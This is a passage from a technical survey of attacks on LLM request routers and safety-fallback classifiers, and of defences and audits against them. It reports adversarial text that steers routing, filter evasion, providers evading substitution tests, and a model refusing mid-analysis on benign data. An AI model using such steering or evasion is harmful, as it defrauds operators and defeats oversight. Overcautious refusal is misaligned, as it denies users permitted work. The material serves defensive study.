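When Shafran and colleagues could see the target router's scores, they could send almost any request to the strong model by adding one fixed piece of text. They made ten such texts for each of the four routers and tested them on three sets of questions. On average, between 73% and 100% of the weak model's requests moved to the strong model, and none moved the other way. With GPT-4 as the strong model, the share of correct mathematics answers rose from 62–68% to 85–90%, so a user who added the text would have got better answers for the same price.

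Zhang and colleagues attacked the same four routers with GPT-4o as the strong model. On mathematics problems, attackers who could see the routers' scores diverted to the strong model 86% to 99% of the requests that would have gone to the weak one. Attackers with no access to the router diverted 41% to 90%.

Steering requests to the weak model was less reliable. When the attacker had access to the scores, the success rate on mathematics problems ranged from 10% for the Llama-based router to 95% for the matrix factorisation router, where the service's accuracy fell from 38% to 15%. On multiple-choice questions, the attack on the Llama-based router backfired, reducing the weak model's share from 50% to 32.5%. Zhang and colleagues think added text tends to make a request look more complex, whatever the attacker intends.

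Tang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Route to Rome Attack*, allowed themselves less information. They could see only which model the target router chose for each of 120 requests. They trained an imitation of the router on those choices, combined it with several public routers, and used the result to design the added text. The table shows the average share of requests that went to strong models across six sets of questions.

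| Router | Unmodified requests | Steered requests |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, similarity-weighted ranking | 24% | 77% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 40% | 89% |
| RouteLLM, matrix factorisation | 56% | 95% |
| RouteLLM, causal language model | 62% | 81% |
| GraphRouter | 64% | 87% |
| P2L | 67% | 74% |
| RouterDC | 72% | 94% |
| OpenRouter (commercial) | 27% | 74% |

Tang and colleagues call the right-hand column the attack success rate, but it includes requests that would have gone to a strong model anyway. GraphRouter sent every mathematics problem to a strong model before and after the attack, which counts as 100% success even though the attack changed nothing. The increase in the share of requests sent to a strong model is a better measure, and for P2L it was only 7 percentage points.

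### Success against commercial routers

Shafran and colleagues also tried their texts on commercial routers in late 2024, using 72 open-ended questions. They had developed the texts on the research routers, so they were testing whether the same texts would work on other routers.

Unify's router was the most vulnerable. Between 79% and 91% of the requests it had been sending to Mixtral moved to GPT-4o, and the average cost rose by a factor of 1.7. The figure for NotDiamond was 15% to 21%, but NotDiamond had already been sending 82% of the questions to GPT-4o, so that result is based on about 13 questions.

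Nine of the 40 texts made OpenRouter send every question to GPT-4o, which raised the total cost from 3 cents to 25 cents. The other 31 had no effect, and Shafran and colleagues could not explain the difference. They left out a fourth service, Martian, because it seemed to use the same model whatever list of models they gave it.

The attack by Tang and colleagues on OpenRouter was more consistent. It raised the cost per token by a factor of 2.7 on multiple-choice questions and 2.9 on questions from RouterArena, and collecting the 120 choices cost less than a dollar. Strong models received an average of 37% of unmodified mathematics problems, but the standard deviation between runs was 53 percentage points, so part of the rise on mathematics problems may be noise. The strong models' share of RouterArena questions rose from 25% to 93%, which is much harder to attribute to chance because that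 baseline barely varied.

The evidence on GPT-5 is weaker. ChatGPT didn't show whether its automatic mode had used a quick model or a reasoning model, so Tang and colleagues had to infer it from the answers to 50 questions. A language model judged the answer to the steered version better in 32 of the 50 comparisons (64%). Fair coin flips would give a split at least this uneven about one time in 15.

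Tang and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell GPT-5's reasoning answers from its quick ones. Its average score rose from 0.41 without steering to 0.69 with it, compared with 0.23 for known quick answers and 0.87 for known reasoning answers. Successful steering would produce this rise, but the added text may also have changed the style of the answers directly. They checked that added text didn't lower accuracy on a fixed model, but that test used other texts and didn't examine style.

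Telling users which model answered can also help attackers. The attack on OpenRouter depended on that information, and Tang and colleagues found that four commercial platforms, including Microsoft's, provide it. Hiding the model's name would make such attacks harder, but Shafran and colleagues succeeded against Unify with texts they had made without querying it. Since hiding the name would take information from honest users without stopping every attacker, it is probably better to keep showing it and use other defences.

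Attackers might also tamper with a router's training data. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that if a service retrains its router on its own traffic, an attacker could plant requests that bias later versions. Kassem and colleagues interpret the close match between misrouted harmful prompts and one router's training data as a possible sign of a backdoor, though ordinary bias in the data would also produce it. Neither work demonstrates such an attack.

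### Perplexity filters

The text in many of these attacks is gibberish, so an obvious defence is to filter out unnatural requests. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

where p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

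Shafran and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and flagged every mathematics request that scored above 55. The filter caught 97% of the steered requests and flagged 3% of the ordinary ones. They then made new text, chosen for normal perplexity as well as a high router score, and the same filter caught none of it. These results come from one router and one piece of text. Across ten texts for each router, steered mathematics requests still had higher perplexity than ordinary ones in about two-thirds of pairings. On the other two sets of questions, the figure was 50% to 55%, close to chance.

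On multiple-choice questions, evading the filter lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66% against the BERT router and from 90% to 59% against the similarity-weighted router, but by only 4 to 6 points against the other two. So a perplexity filter is worth having if it adds almost no overhead, but it can't be the main defence.

Perplexity filtering also fails against attackers who write readable text. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, open-ended questions had an average perplexity of 49, which rose only to 52 when readable text was added.

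A language model could judge whether each request looks natural, or paraphrase it to remove odd text. Shafran and colleagues consider both impractical because they require an extra model call per request, but whether that call is too expensive depends on prices. In the earlier example, where the strong model is 20 times as expensive as the weak one, paraphrasing every request with the weak model would raise the router's cost from 6.7 to about 7.7 times the weak model's fee, which still leaves most of the savings.

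Shafran and colleagues also object to paraphrasing because models are sensitive to wording, so a paraphrase may get a worse answer. An operator could avoid this by having the router score the paraphrase but sending the original text to the chosen model. They didn't test either version of paraphrasing.

### Learned detectors

RerouteGuard is a small neural network that reads each request before the router does. Zhang and colleagues trained it on pairs of requests, some ordinary and some with added text, to tell whether the two requests in a pair were of the same kind. In use, it compares a new request with four ordinary ones and blocks it if it differs in kind from at least three of them, according to the network. The check takes about 9 milliseconds.

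Comparing pairs mattered a great deal. A version that judged each request by itself did well on open-ended questions but flagged more than 85% of ordinary multiple-choice and mathematics questions. It had apparently learned what chat requests look like and treated other formats as attacks.

On test sets with equal numbers of ordinary and steered requests, RerouteGuard was right at least 99% of the time. Two general-purpose guard models did badly, one flagging nearly every request and the other doing no better than chance.

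Zhang and colleagues give RerouteGuard's average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in their introduction and under 4% in their conclusion. The higher figure may reflect a separate test on 11,421 complex requests, where the detector was right 96% of the time. The difference matters because attacks are probably rare. If 1,000 in a million requests are attacks and the detector catches them all, about 1 in 26 blocked requests is an attack at a 2.5% false-alarm rate, and about 1 in 41 at 4%. If false alarms are more common among complex requests, they also affect the people who most need the strong model.

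An operator could send flagged requests to the weak model instead of blocking them. This would be kinder to honest users and would still stop anyone trying to run up costs. But it would help an attacker who wants to degrade answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested RerouteGuard against attackers who adapt to it. When the attacker could see the detector's output and the router's scores, none of the attacks succeeded. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and the router, 26% to 32% succeeded, compared with 86% to 99% without the detector. This is a much better result than the perplexity filter's, but the designers ran the test themselves, using two attack methods that the detector had been trained on. They didn't adapt the readable attack because, they argued, it uses no feedback, but a real attacker would at least notice which requests were blocked.

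*Route to Rome Attack* came after RerouteGuard and adds text to the end of a request, whereas RerouteGuard was trained on text added to the beginning. Nobody appears to have published a test of RerouteGuard against this attack. Tang and colleagues tried only a simple defence, inserting spaces into the added text, which lowered the strong models' share by at most 10 points.

### Limits per user

Unlike filters and detectors, a quota doesn't have to recognise an attack. If the operator stops using the strong model once its share reaches ε, no wording of a request can push the share above ε.

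A single quota for the whole service would protect the operator's budget, but an attacker could use it up and leave everyone else with the weak model. Shafran and colleagues suggest giving each user a separate threshold instead, which the service would adjust to keep that user's share of strong-model answers roughly constant.

Suppose a request costs 1 unit on the weak model and 20 on the strong one. A user whose requests are split evenly between them costs an average of 10.5 units per request. Steering every request to the strong model raises that to 20, but limiting each user to 60% strong-model answers would hold it to 12.4. The limit also restricts an honest programmer whose questions are all hard. A service could let such users pay for the extra strong-model answers. Charging by the model that answered would remove any financial incentive to steer.

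The main weakness is that one person can open many accounts. If a service needs 20 requests to set a user's threshold, someone with 100 accounts gets 2,000 unrestricted requests. Requiring a payment card or a deposit would help.

The limit should also count money instead of requests, since one request to a reasoning model can cost far more than another. According to the security company Invicti, the 2026 edition of OWASP's widely used list of security risks for language-model applications makes this point and calls for spending caps. Tang and colleagues also recommend rate limits and monitoring for unusual patterns, but neither they nor Shafran and colleagues measured how well such limits work.

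Limits on use of the strong model don't protect a user whose requests someone else is steering to a weaker model, because that user's account would just show unusually low costs.

### Second opinions and sturdier routers

Having several routers vote failed as a defense in tests by Zhang and colleagues. With four routers voting, at least 99% of attacks succeeded, because the same text misled most of the routers. Attacks succeeded more often against the vote than against the Llama-based router alone.

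A second check works better if it looks at something different. A cascade's judge reads the weak model's answer, so it could catch a hard question that someone had steered to that model. It would help less when someone steers a request to the strong model, because the answer is good and the only problem is the price. Moslem and Kelleher describe a related check that protects against bad models rather than misleading requests. A supervisor model can disable suspicious models in the portfolio, and in one study this recovered most of the lost performance.

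Designers can also build resistance into the router itself. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) trains the rule that allocates requests on the worst small change an attacker could make to each input. In simplified form, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \text{loss}\big(R(x + \delta)\big)\Big]$$

where Δ is the set of changes the designer wants to withstand. The method comes with theoretical guarantees, but a guarantee of this kind covers only changes in Δ. Added text can be long and can take many forms, so it is hard to define a set that includes every realistic attack. Designers also have to balance resistance to attack against ordinary performance.

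### The same minimum safeguards for every model

The most dependable defence for safety is to make sure that none of the models the router can reach is dangerous. Bhatti and Vaddina point out that an attacker who can force requests onto a cheap model makes the system as harmful as that model. They assumed an attacker could do this and didn't test an attack, but the conclusion holds for any router that an attacker controls.

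A simple bound shows what minimum safeguards achieve. Even if an attacker chooses the worst model for every request in a test set,

$$\overline{h_{R(x)}(x)} \;\le\; \overline{\max_m h_m(x)} \;\le\; \sum_m \overline{h_m}$$

where the bars again mean averages over requests. The bound is no comfort when one of the models is compliant. But if better safeguards brought two models' unsafe-answer rates on dangerous requests down to 1% and 2%, no routing decision could push the rate on those requests above 3%. The bound needs only separate tests of each model with its safeguards on, so it holds even if the router fails completely. It doesn't cover new kinds of request that the tests left out.

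Bhatti and Vaddina also found that defences can matter more than the choice of model. In a test where attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads, GPT-4o's rate of harm was 47.7% without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest defence. A cheap model with a good filter may therefore be safer than an expensive model without one. They conclude that evaluators should treat each combination of model and defence as a separate member of the portfolio.

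The minimum should apply to expected damage, so the filters don't have to be identical. A model that can't help much with an attack can have lighter checks, as GPT-5.6 Luna does in Codex, provided someone has measured how much it can help. An operator who adds a model to save money therefore has to test it, and perhaps pay for a filter, before the router can use it.

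## How can a selector be audited?

Good safeguards on every model limit the harm a router can do, but they don't show how well the router chooses. To measure that, an auditor has to compare the router's choices with the alternatives. Operators are best placed to do this because they can log every request and rerun it on any of their models. Outsiders see only the answers and perhaps a label.

### What to log

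An operator should record six things for each request. A developer who builds on Claude can get only the first three.

| Item | What an auditor uses it for | Where a developer finds it in Claude's API |
|---|---|---|
| Model requested | Spotting a switch | The developer's own request |
| Serving model | Crediting the answer to the right model | The response's "model" field |
| Trigger category | Sorting errors by subject | The fallback marker or the refusal details |
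| Score | Seeing how close the decision was | Not returned |
| Threshold | Reproducing the decision | Not returned |
| Router or classifier version | Separating results from before and after an update | Not returned |

The classifier's score shows how to fix a mistake. If a harmless question about yeast scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.40, a slightly higher threshold would have let it through. If it scored 0.95, the classifier needs retraining.

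When Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as "cyber" and Opus 4.8 answers it, the "model" field in the response names Opus 4.8, and the content begins with a marker that gives both models and the category. A separate usage record lists each attempt. In Anthropic's example, Fable's attempt produced no output and Opus 4.8's produced 264 tokens.

Later turns are easier to miss because, when the API sends them straight to Opus 4.8, no model declines and the answers carry no marker. If the classifier flags the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, Opus 4.8 may write the last eight answers, but a program that counts markers will find only one. An auditor can still identify the later turns from the usage record, which has an entry for the fallback model and none for Fable.

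Streamed answers can also be attributed to the wrong model. The API names Fable at the start of the stream. If the classifier then interrupts the answer and Opus 4.8 finishes it, software that reads the model's name only at the start will attribute the whole answer to Fable.

Monitoring based on error rates also misses refusals, because the API returns them as successful responses. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and fallback answers separately and to set an alert on the gap between them. A widening gap could mean that part of an app has no fallback configured.

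### Running a sample through every model

A log records what the router chose but not how the other models would have answered. The most direct remedy is a shadow test, in which the operator runs every model on a sample of past requests and grades all the answers. The result is a table like those Bischl and colleagues collected for solvers in ASlib.

Suppose a shadow test of 2,000 requests on a strong and a weak model gives these results.

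| Which models answer well | Requests | Router chose a model that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,500 | 0 |
| Strong only | 300 | 60 |
| Weak only | 50 | 30 |
| Neither | 150 | 150 |

The router made 90 avoidable mistakes, which is 4.5% of all requests but 26% of the 350 on which the choice mattered. It failed on 240 requests in total. Always using the strong model would have failed on 200, and perfect choices would have failed on 150, so the gap closed is −80%. The operator can now judge whether the savings justify 40 more failures than the strong model alone would have had.

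Running the test is cheap. At the earlier prices of 1 unit per request for the weak model and 20 for the strong one, running both on 2,000 requests costs 42,000 units. Routing a million requests at 6.7 units each costs 6.7 million units, so the test adds about 0.6%. Grading the answers may well cost more than producing them.

Ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous requests for a safety audit. If 100 requests per million are dangerous, a sample of 2,000 would most likely contain none. The operator therefore has to add known dangerous requests, run them on every model with its usual filters, and keep the answers away from users. Comparing the results with the router's choices reveals the covariance between where the router sends a request and which models fail on it, which testing each model separately would miss.

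Conversations and agent tasks are harder to replay. The operator can rerun the fourth turn of a conversation with the same history, but the user might have written something else after a different first answer. For an agent, the operator also needs a copy of the files and tools as they were at the time.

### Sending a small random share elsewhere

Some outcomes depend on a real user, such as whether a programmer kept the suggested code. To measure those, the operator can override the router at random for a small share of requests and record what happens. The data can then be used to estimate how a different routing rule would have performed:

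$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\mathbb{1}[a_i = \pi(x_i)]\; y_i}{p_i}$$

Here n is the number of logged requests, x_i is the i-th request, a_i is the model that answered it, and π(x_i) is the model that the rule under study would have chosen. The indicator 𝟙[a_i = π(x_i)] is 1 if the two models are the same and 0 otherwise, so only matching requests count. The outcome y_i might be 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one. The probability that the live system would choose a_i for that request is p_i. Dividing by p_i gives each matching request enough weight to also represent similar requests that went to other models.

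Take 1,000 requests, of which the router picks the weak model for 600 and the strong model for 400. The service follows the router 90% of the time and uses the other model 10% of the time. The strong model therefore answers 60 of the first group and 360 of the second. It gives 3 bad answers in the first group and 36 in the second. The estimated rate of bad answers if the strong model had answered everything is

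$$\frac{1}{1000}\left(\frac{3}{0.1} + \frac{36}{0.9}\right) = 7\%$$

A plain average of the strong model's results would give 39 out of 420, or 9.3%. That figure is too high because the router had sent the strong model most of the hard requests.

A smaller random share affects fewer users but makes the estimate noisier. In this example, one more bad answer among the 60 raises the estimate by 1 percentage point. With a random share of 1%, the strong model would answer only about 6 of those 600 requests, and one bad answer would raise the estimate by 10 points. If the service never overrides the router, some of the probabilities are zero, and collecting more data won't fix the estimate. The operator also has to log p_i when each request is routed, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

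An operator should send flagged requests about weapons to the strong model only in a shadow test, where nobody receives the answers. Sending a random share of unflagged requests to the fallback model is much safer, and it shows how much honest users would lose if the classifier flagged more requests. Because a conversation tends to stay with the fallback model once it has been sent there, the operator should randomise whole conversations instead of single requests.

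### Breaking errors down

An average can hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 dangerous requests, 900 in English and 100 in another language. A classifier that catches 950 of them could be catching 882 of the English requests (98%) but only 68 of the others (68%). An attacker who noticed this would write in the other language.

Operators should therefore report missed cases and false alarms separately by topic, language and user group. Topic and language are easy to determine from the text. User groups are harder to identify because a service may not know who is a student or a virologist, and asking everyone would create a privacy problem. Account type is a rough substitute, and volunteers who state their occupation could provide a better one.

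It is also useful to report when a safeguard acts. The biology software company LatchBio found that, on most of its benchmarks, most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these cases it had opened a particular type of data file, so the trigger may have been the data rather than the user's question. A test that sends only opening questions would miss most of these refusals.

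A detailed breakdown produces false alarms. Twenty topics and 10 languages make 200 combinations, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 10 of them even if the classifier were equally good on all of them. The operator should retest any flagged group on new requests before changing anything.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Small groups raise another problem. If the classifier catches all 30 dangerous requests in some language, its true miss rate there could still be almost 10%. The reason is that a classifier with miss rate r catches n independent requests in a row with probability (1 − r)^n. The highest miss rate that is reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

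$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a selector misses none of 3,000 dangerous test requests, r could therefore still be about 0.1%. At that rate, a selector that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a month would miss about 10 of them.

The tests must also be able to reveal a failure when one occurs. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive a formula that takes this into account. They were studying services that secretly send some requests to another model, but the arithmetic is the same:

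$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon\, q}$$

where ε is the failure rate, q is the chance that a test exposes a failure, and δ is the accepted risk of seeing none. With δ at 5%, ε at 0.1% and q at 1, n is about 3,000. If the grader recognises only half of the unsafe answers, q is 0.5 and the auditor needs about 6,000 tests.

Comparing two versions of a selector takes far more test requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update doubled the miss rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, an operator would need about 23,500 dangerous requests for each version. Few test sets are that large, so such an increase could go unnoticed.

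Rewording a few questions many times doesn't solve this. If an auditor writes 60 versions of each of 50 questions, the 3,000 results are not independent, because a classifier that recognises one version will probably recognise many others. In the worst case, they provide no more information than 50 tests, and the miss rate could still be as high as about 6% even if the auditor finds no misses. Even 3,000 unrelated requests cover only what the auditor thought to write, so the operator also needs adversarial tests.

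Real traffic can fill some of the gap if reviewers concentrate on unflagged requests that scored close to the threshold. This is a good way to find misses, but it can't show how few there are. In the earlier example, the classifier missed 5 dangerous requests among the 989,906 it didn't flag. Suppose reviewers read the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores and find 4 of the 5. They also read a random 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about 980 requests, and find none. By the same formula, finding none in that sample is compatible with a rate as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 more dangerous requests.

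### Which model is an API serving?

Outsiders can't run a shadow test on a company's private logs. They can, however, use the text of the answers to test whether an API is serving the model it advertises. In the method that Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, propose, the auditor sends the same prompts repeatedly to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity k of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The auditor then computes

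$$\overline{k(\text{API},\text{API})} + \overline{k(\text{copy},\text{copy})} - 2\,\overline{k(\text{API},\text{copy})}$$

where each bar is an average over pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, answers match across the sets about as often as within them, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the answers between the two sets many times shows how large a result chance alone would produce.

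With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against subtle changes such as watermarks or quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Replacing the model outright was easier to detect. The test detected every such swap except some between close relatives in the Llama family, for which its power was around 75%.

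Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024 and flagged 11. A flag shows that an endpoint's outputs differ from the published model's, but the cause could be quantisation or a wrong setting rather than a swap. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) points out that the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried, so passing it can't certify that a provider is honest.

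Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways to beat such tests. When a provider sent only 20% of requests to a quantised version, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution at roughly its false-alarm rate of 5%. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

Newer tests are better at detecting partial substitution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, start from the fact that a text usually looks slightly odd to any model other than the one that wrote it. They run the advertised model themselves and give each answer the score

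$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

where s_t is how surprising the advertised model finds token t, H_t is how surprising it expects the token to be, and σ_t² is the variance of that surprise. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method first adjusts for an overall shift. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one setup, more than 7 such answers out of 200 were enough for a flag.

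IRIS, Zhang and colleagues' test, prompts a model for random numbers. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases; one might favour the digit 7. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the limit of a model's knowledge, including some to which the model consistently gives a wrong answer that other models don't give.

| Test | Result | Where it fails or doesn't apply |
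|---|---|---|
| API-TAIL | With 10% of requests substituted and 200 tests, power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings | Closed models, because the auditor needs the model's weights |
| IRIS | With 30% substituted and 80 tests, power averaged 85% over 218 pairs of models | Another 54 pairs that were too hard to tell apart |
| KBF | Detected all 155 complete substitutions; in simulations, detected 95% of cases with 15% substituted | Routing that depends on the content of the request |

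Audits still have trouble telling similar models apart. On long answers, API-TAIL detected one provider's version of the advertised model's previous release in at most 7% of audits. In 79% to 99% of audits, it also flagged a provider that openly adds its own instructions to each request. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) describes the further threat of a weaker model trained to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint.

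The last entry in the table matters most for safety routers. A fallback sends some requests to another model based entirely on their content, and a request for random digits will rarely trigger it. An endpoint could therefore pass all three tests and still send every virology question to another model. Fang and colleagues warn that when substitution depends on content, their estimate of the substituted share may not hold for all traffic.

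An outsider who wants to check a safety router has to send requests in the restricted areas. The method by Gao and colleagues works with any prompts, so the auditor could send borderline biology questions to both the service and the suspected fallback model, called under its own name, and compare the answers. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the fallback model is probably answering for the service. The auditor could also check a company's labels this way.

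Trusted hardware could provide stronger evidence by running the model in a protected area of the chip and producing a signed proof of which model and software it used. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced tokens per second by under 3% when a small Llama model handled 64 requests at once. But the provider has to offer the proof, and auditing a router would require the proof to cover the classifier and threshold as well as the model.

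### What a score for a routed model measures

With Claude Fable 5, evaluators could tell when another model had answered, but they had to decide how to count those answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) enabled the fallback to Opus 4.8 and counted its answers towards Fable's score. Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and only 2% of those in a separate test of practical office work.

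Anthropic's figure of under 5% counts sessions, so it doesn't contradict either number. For Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens. This doesn't show an improvement on 8%, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as dozens of short ones.

Vals AI, another independent evaluator, also ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback because Fable refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains. When Vals AI recalculated the scores with every refusal counted as a failure, Fable's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. But its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied about 40% of the correct answers in the higher GPQA Diamond score.

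| How the evaluator counts a refused task | What the score measures | Example for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| By the fallback model's answer | What a user gets from the whole service | 93.18% on GPQA Diamond |
| As a failure | What a user gets from Fable with no fallback | 55.56% on GPQA Diamond |
| Not at all | Fable's ability on tasks its classifiers let through | 22.8% on Agents' Last Exam |

None of these scores measures what Fable could do without its safeguards. The 55.56% mostly reflects how many science questions the classifiers flagged, though it is especially easy to misread as a sign that Fable is bad at science.

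Leaving out refused tasks is fair only if the other models are scored on the same remaining tasks, since these may be easier or harder than average. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, did this. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, against 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 on those same tasks. On tasks where Opus 4.8 took over, the pass rate was 17.6%.

Publishing scores with and without the fallback's help lets readers work out how well the fallback did. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.02% on the programming test Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if the 23 of 267 tasks that had help from a fallback model count as failures. The difference is 16 tasks, so the service passed 16 of those 23 (70%), compared with 86% of the tasks that Fable did alone. The fallback model may be weaker or the flagged tasks may have been harder, and only a shadow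 test could separate the two explanations.

Inspect, a free evaluation tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can record all of this. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect saves the requested model and the serving model for each answer and counts the fallbacks for each task, including later turns that went straight to the fallback model. Without a fallback, a refused task usually scores zero and looks the same as a task the model got wrong. Evaluators can set Inspect to report an error instead.

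UK AISI writes in Inspect's documentation that Anthropic's API doesn't report the trigger category when a fallback model answers, but Anthropic's guide shows the category in the fallback marker. One of them may be out of date, so evaluators who need the category should save the raw responses.

Privacy concerns can prevent an evaluation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic retains prompts for 30 days, so the public did not get an independent result from those tests.

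### When to repeat an audit

An audit can go out of date after any change to a model, the threshold, the classifier or the traffic. How much the operator has to redo depends on what changed.

| Change | What the operator can reuse | What the operator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Stored scores and graded answers | The calculation |
| Classifier or router | Graded answers | Scoring the sample |
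| One model | Scores and the other models' answers | Running and grading the new model |
| Traffic | Results for kinds of request that still occur | Sampling the new kinds of request |

If the mix of traffic changes but the kinds of request stay the same, the operator can reweight the old results. For example, if the share of coding requests doubles, the coding results count twice as much. A new kind of request, such as the first images or the first long agent tasks, needs a new sample.

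Developers may not know when the routing of their requests has changed. Anthropic can change the fallback models it recommends without any change to the developer's code. A developer who has tested a particular fallback model can keep using it by naming it in the request, but can't keep the classifier at a particular version.

Model names are an even weaker guide for outsiders. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent an identical request to six OpenAI model names, 11,600 times each over two months in spring 2026. Each response included a code that was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. They saw between 37 and 223 different codes per name, even for dated versions that developers treat as fixed. A new code may reflect new hardware rather than a change in behaviour, but an auditor still can't tell from the name whether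 the system that passed a test is the one running today. OpenAI's newer API no longer returns the code.

Outsiders can instead run a small test regularly and save the full audit for when something changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) develops tests that use few tokens to detect whether a model has changed since an earlier baseline. For a safety router, the auditor could keep a private set of 200 borderline requests, send them every week in new conversations, and record which model answers each one. If the number sent to the fallback model rises from 100 to 130, the classifier or its threshold has probably changed, and the earlier false-alarm and miss rates no longer apply.
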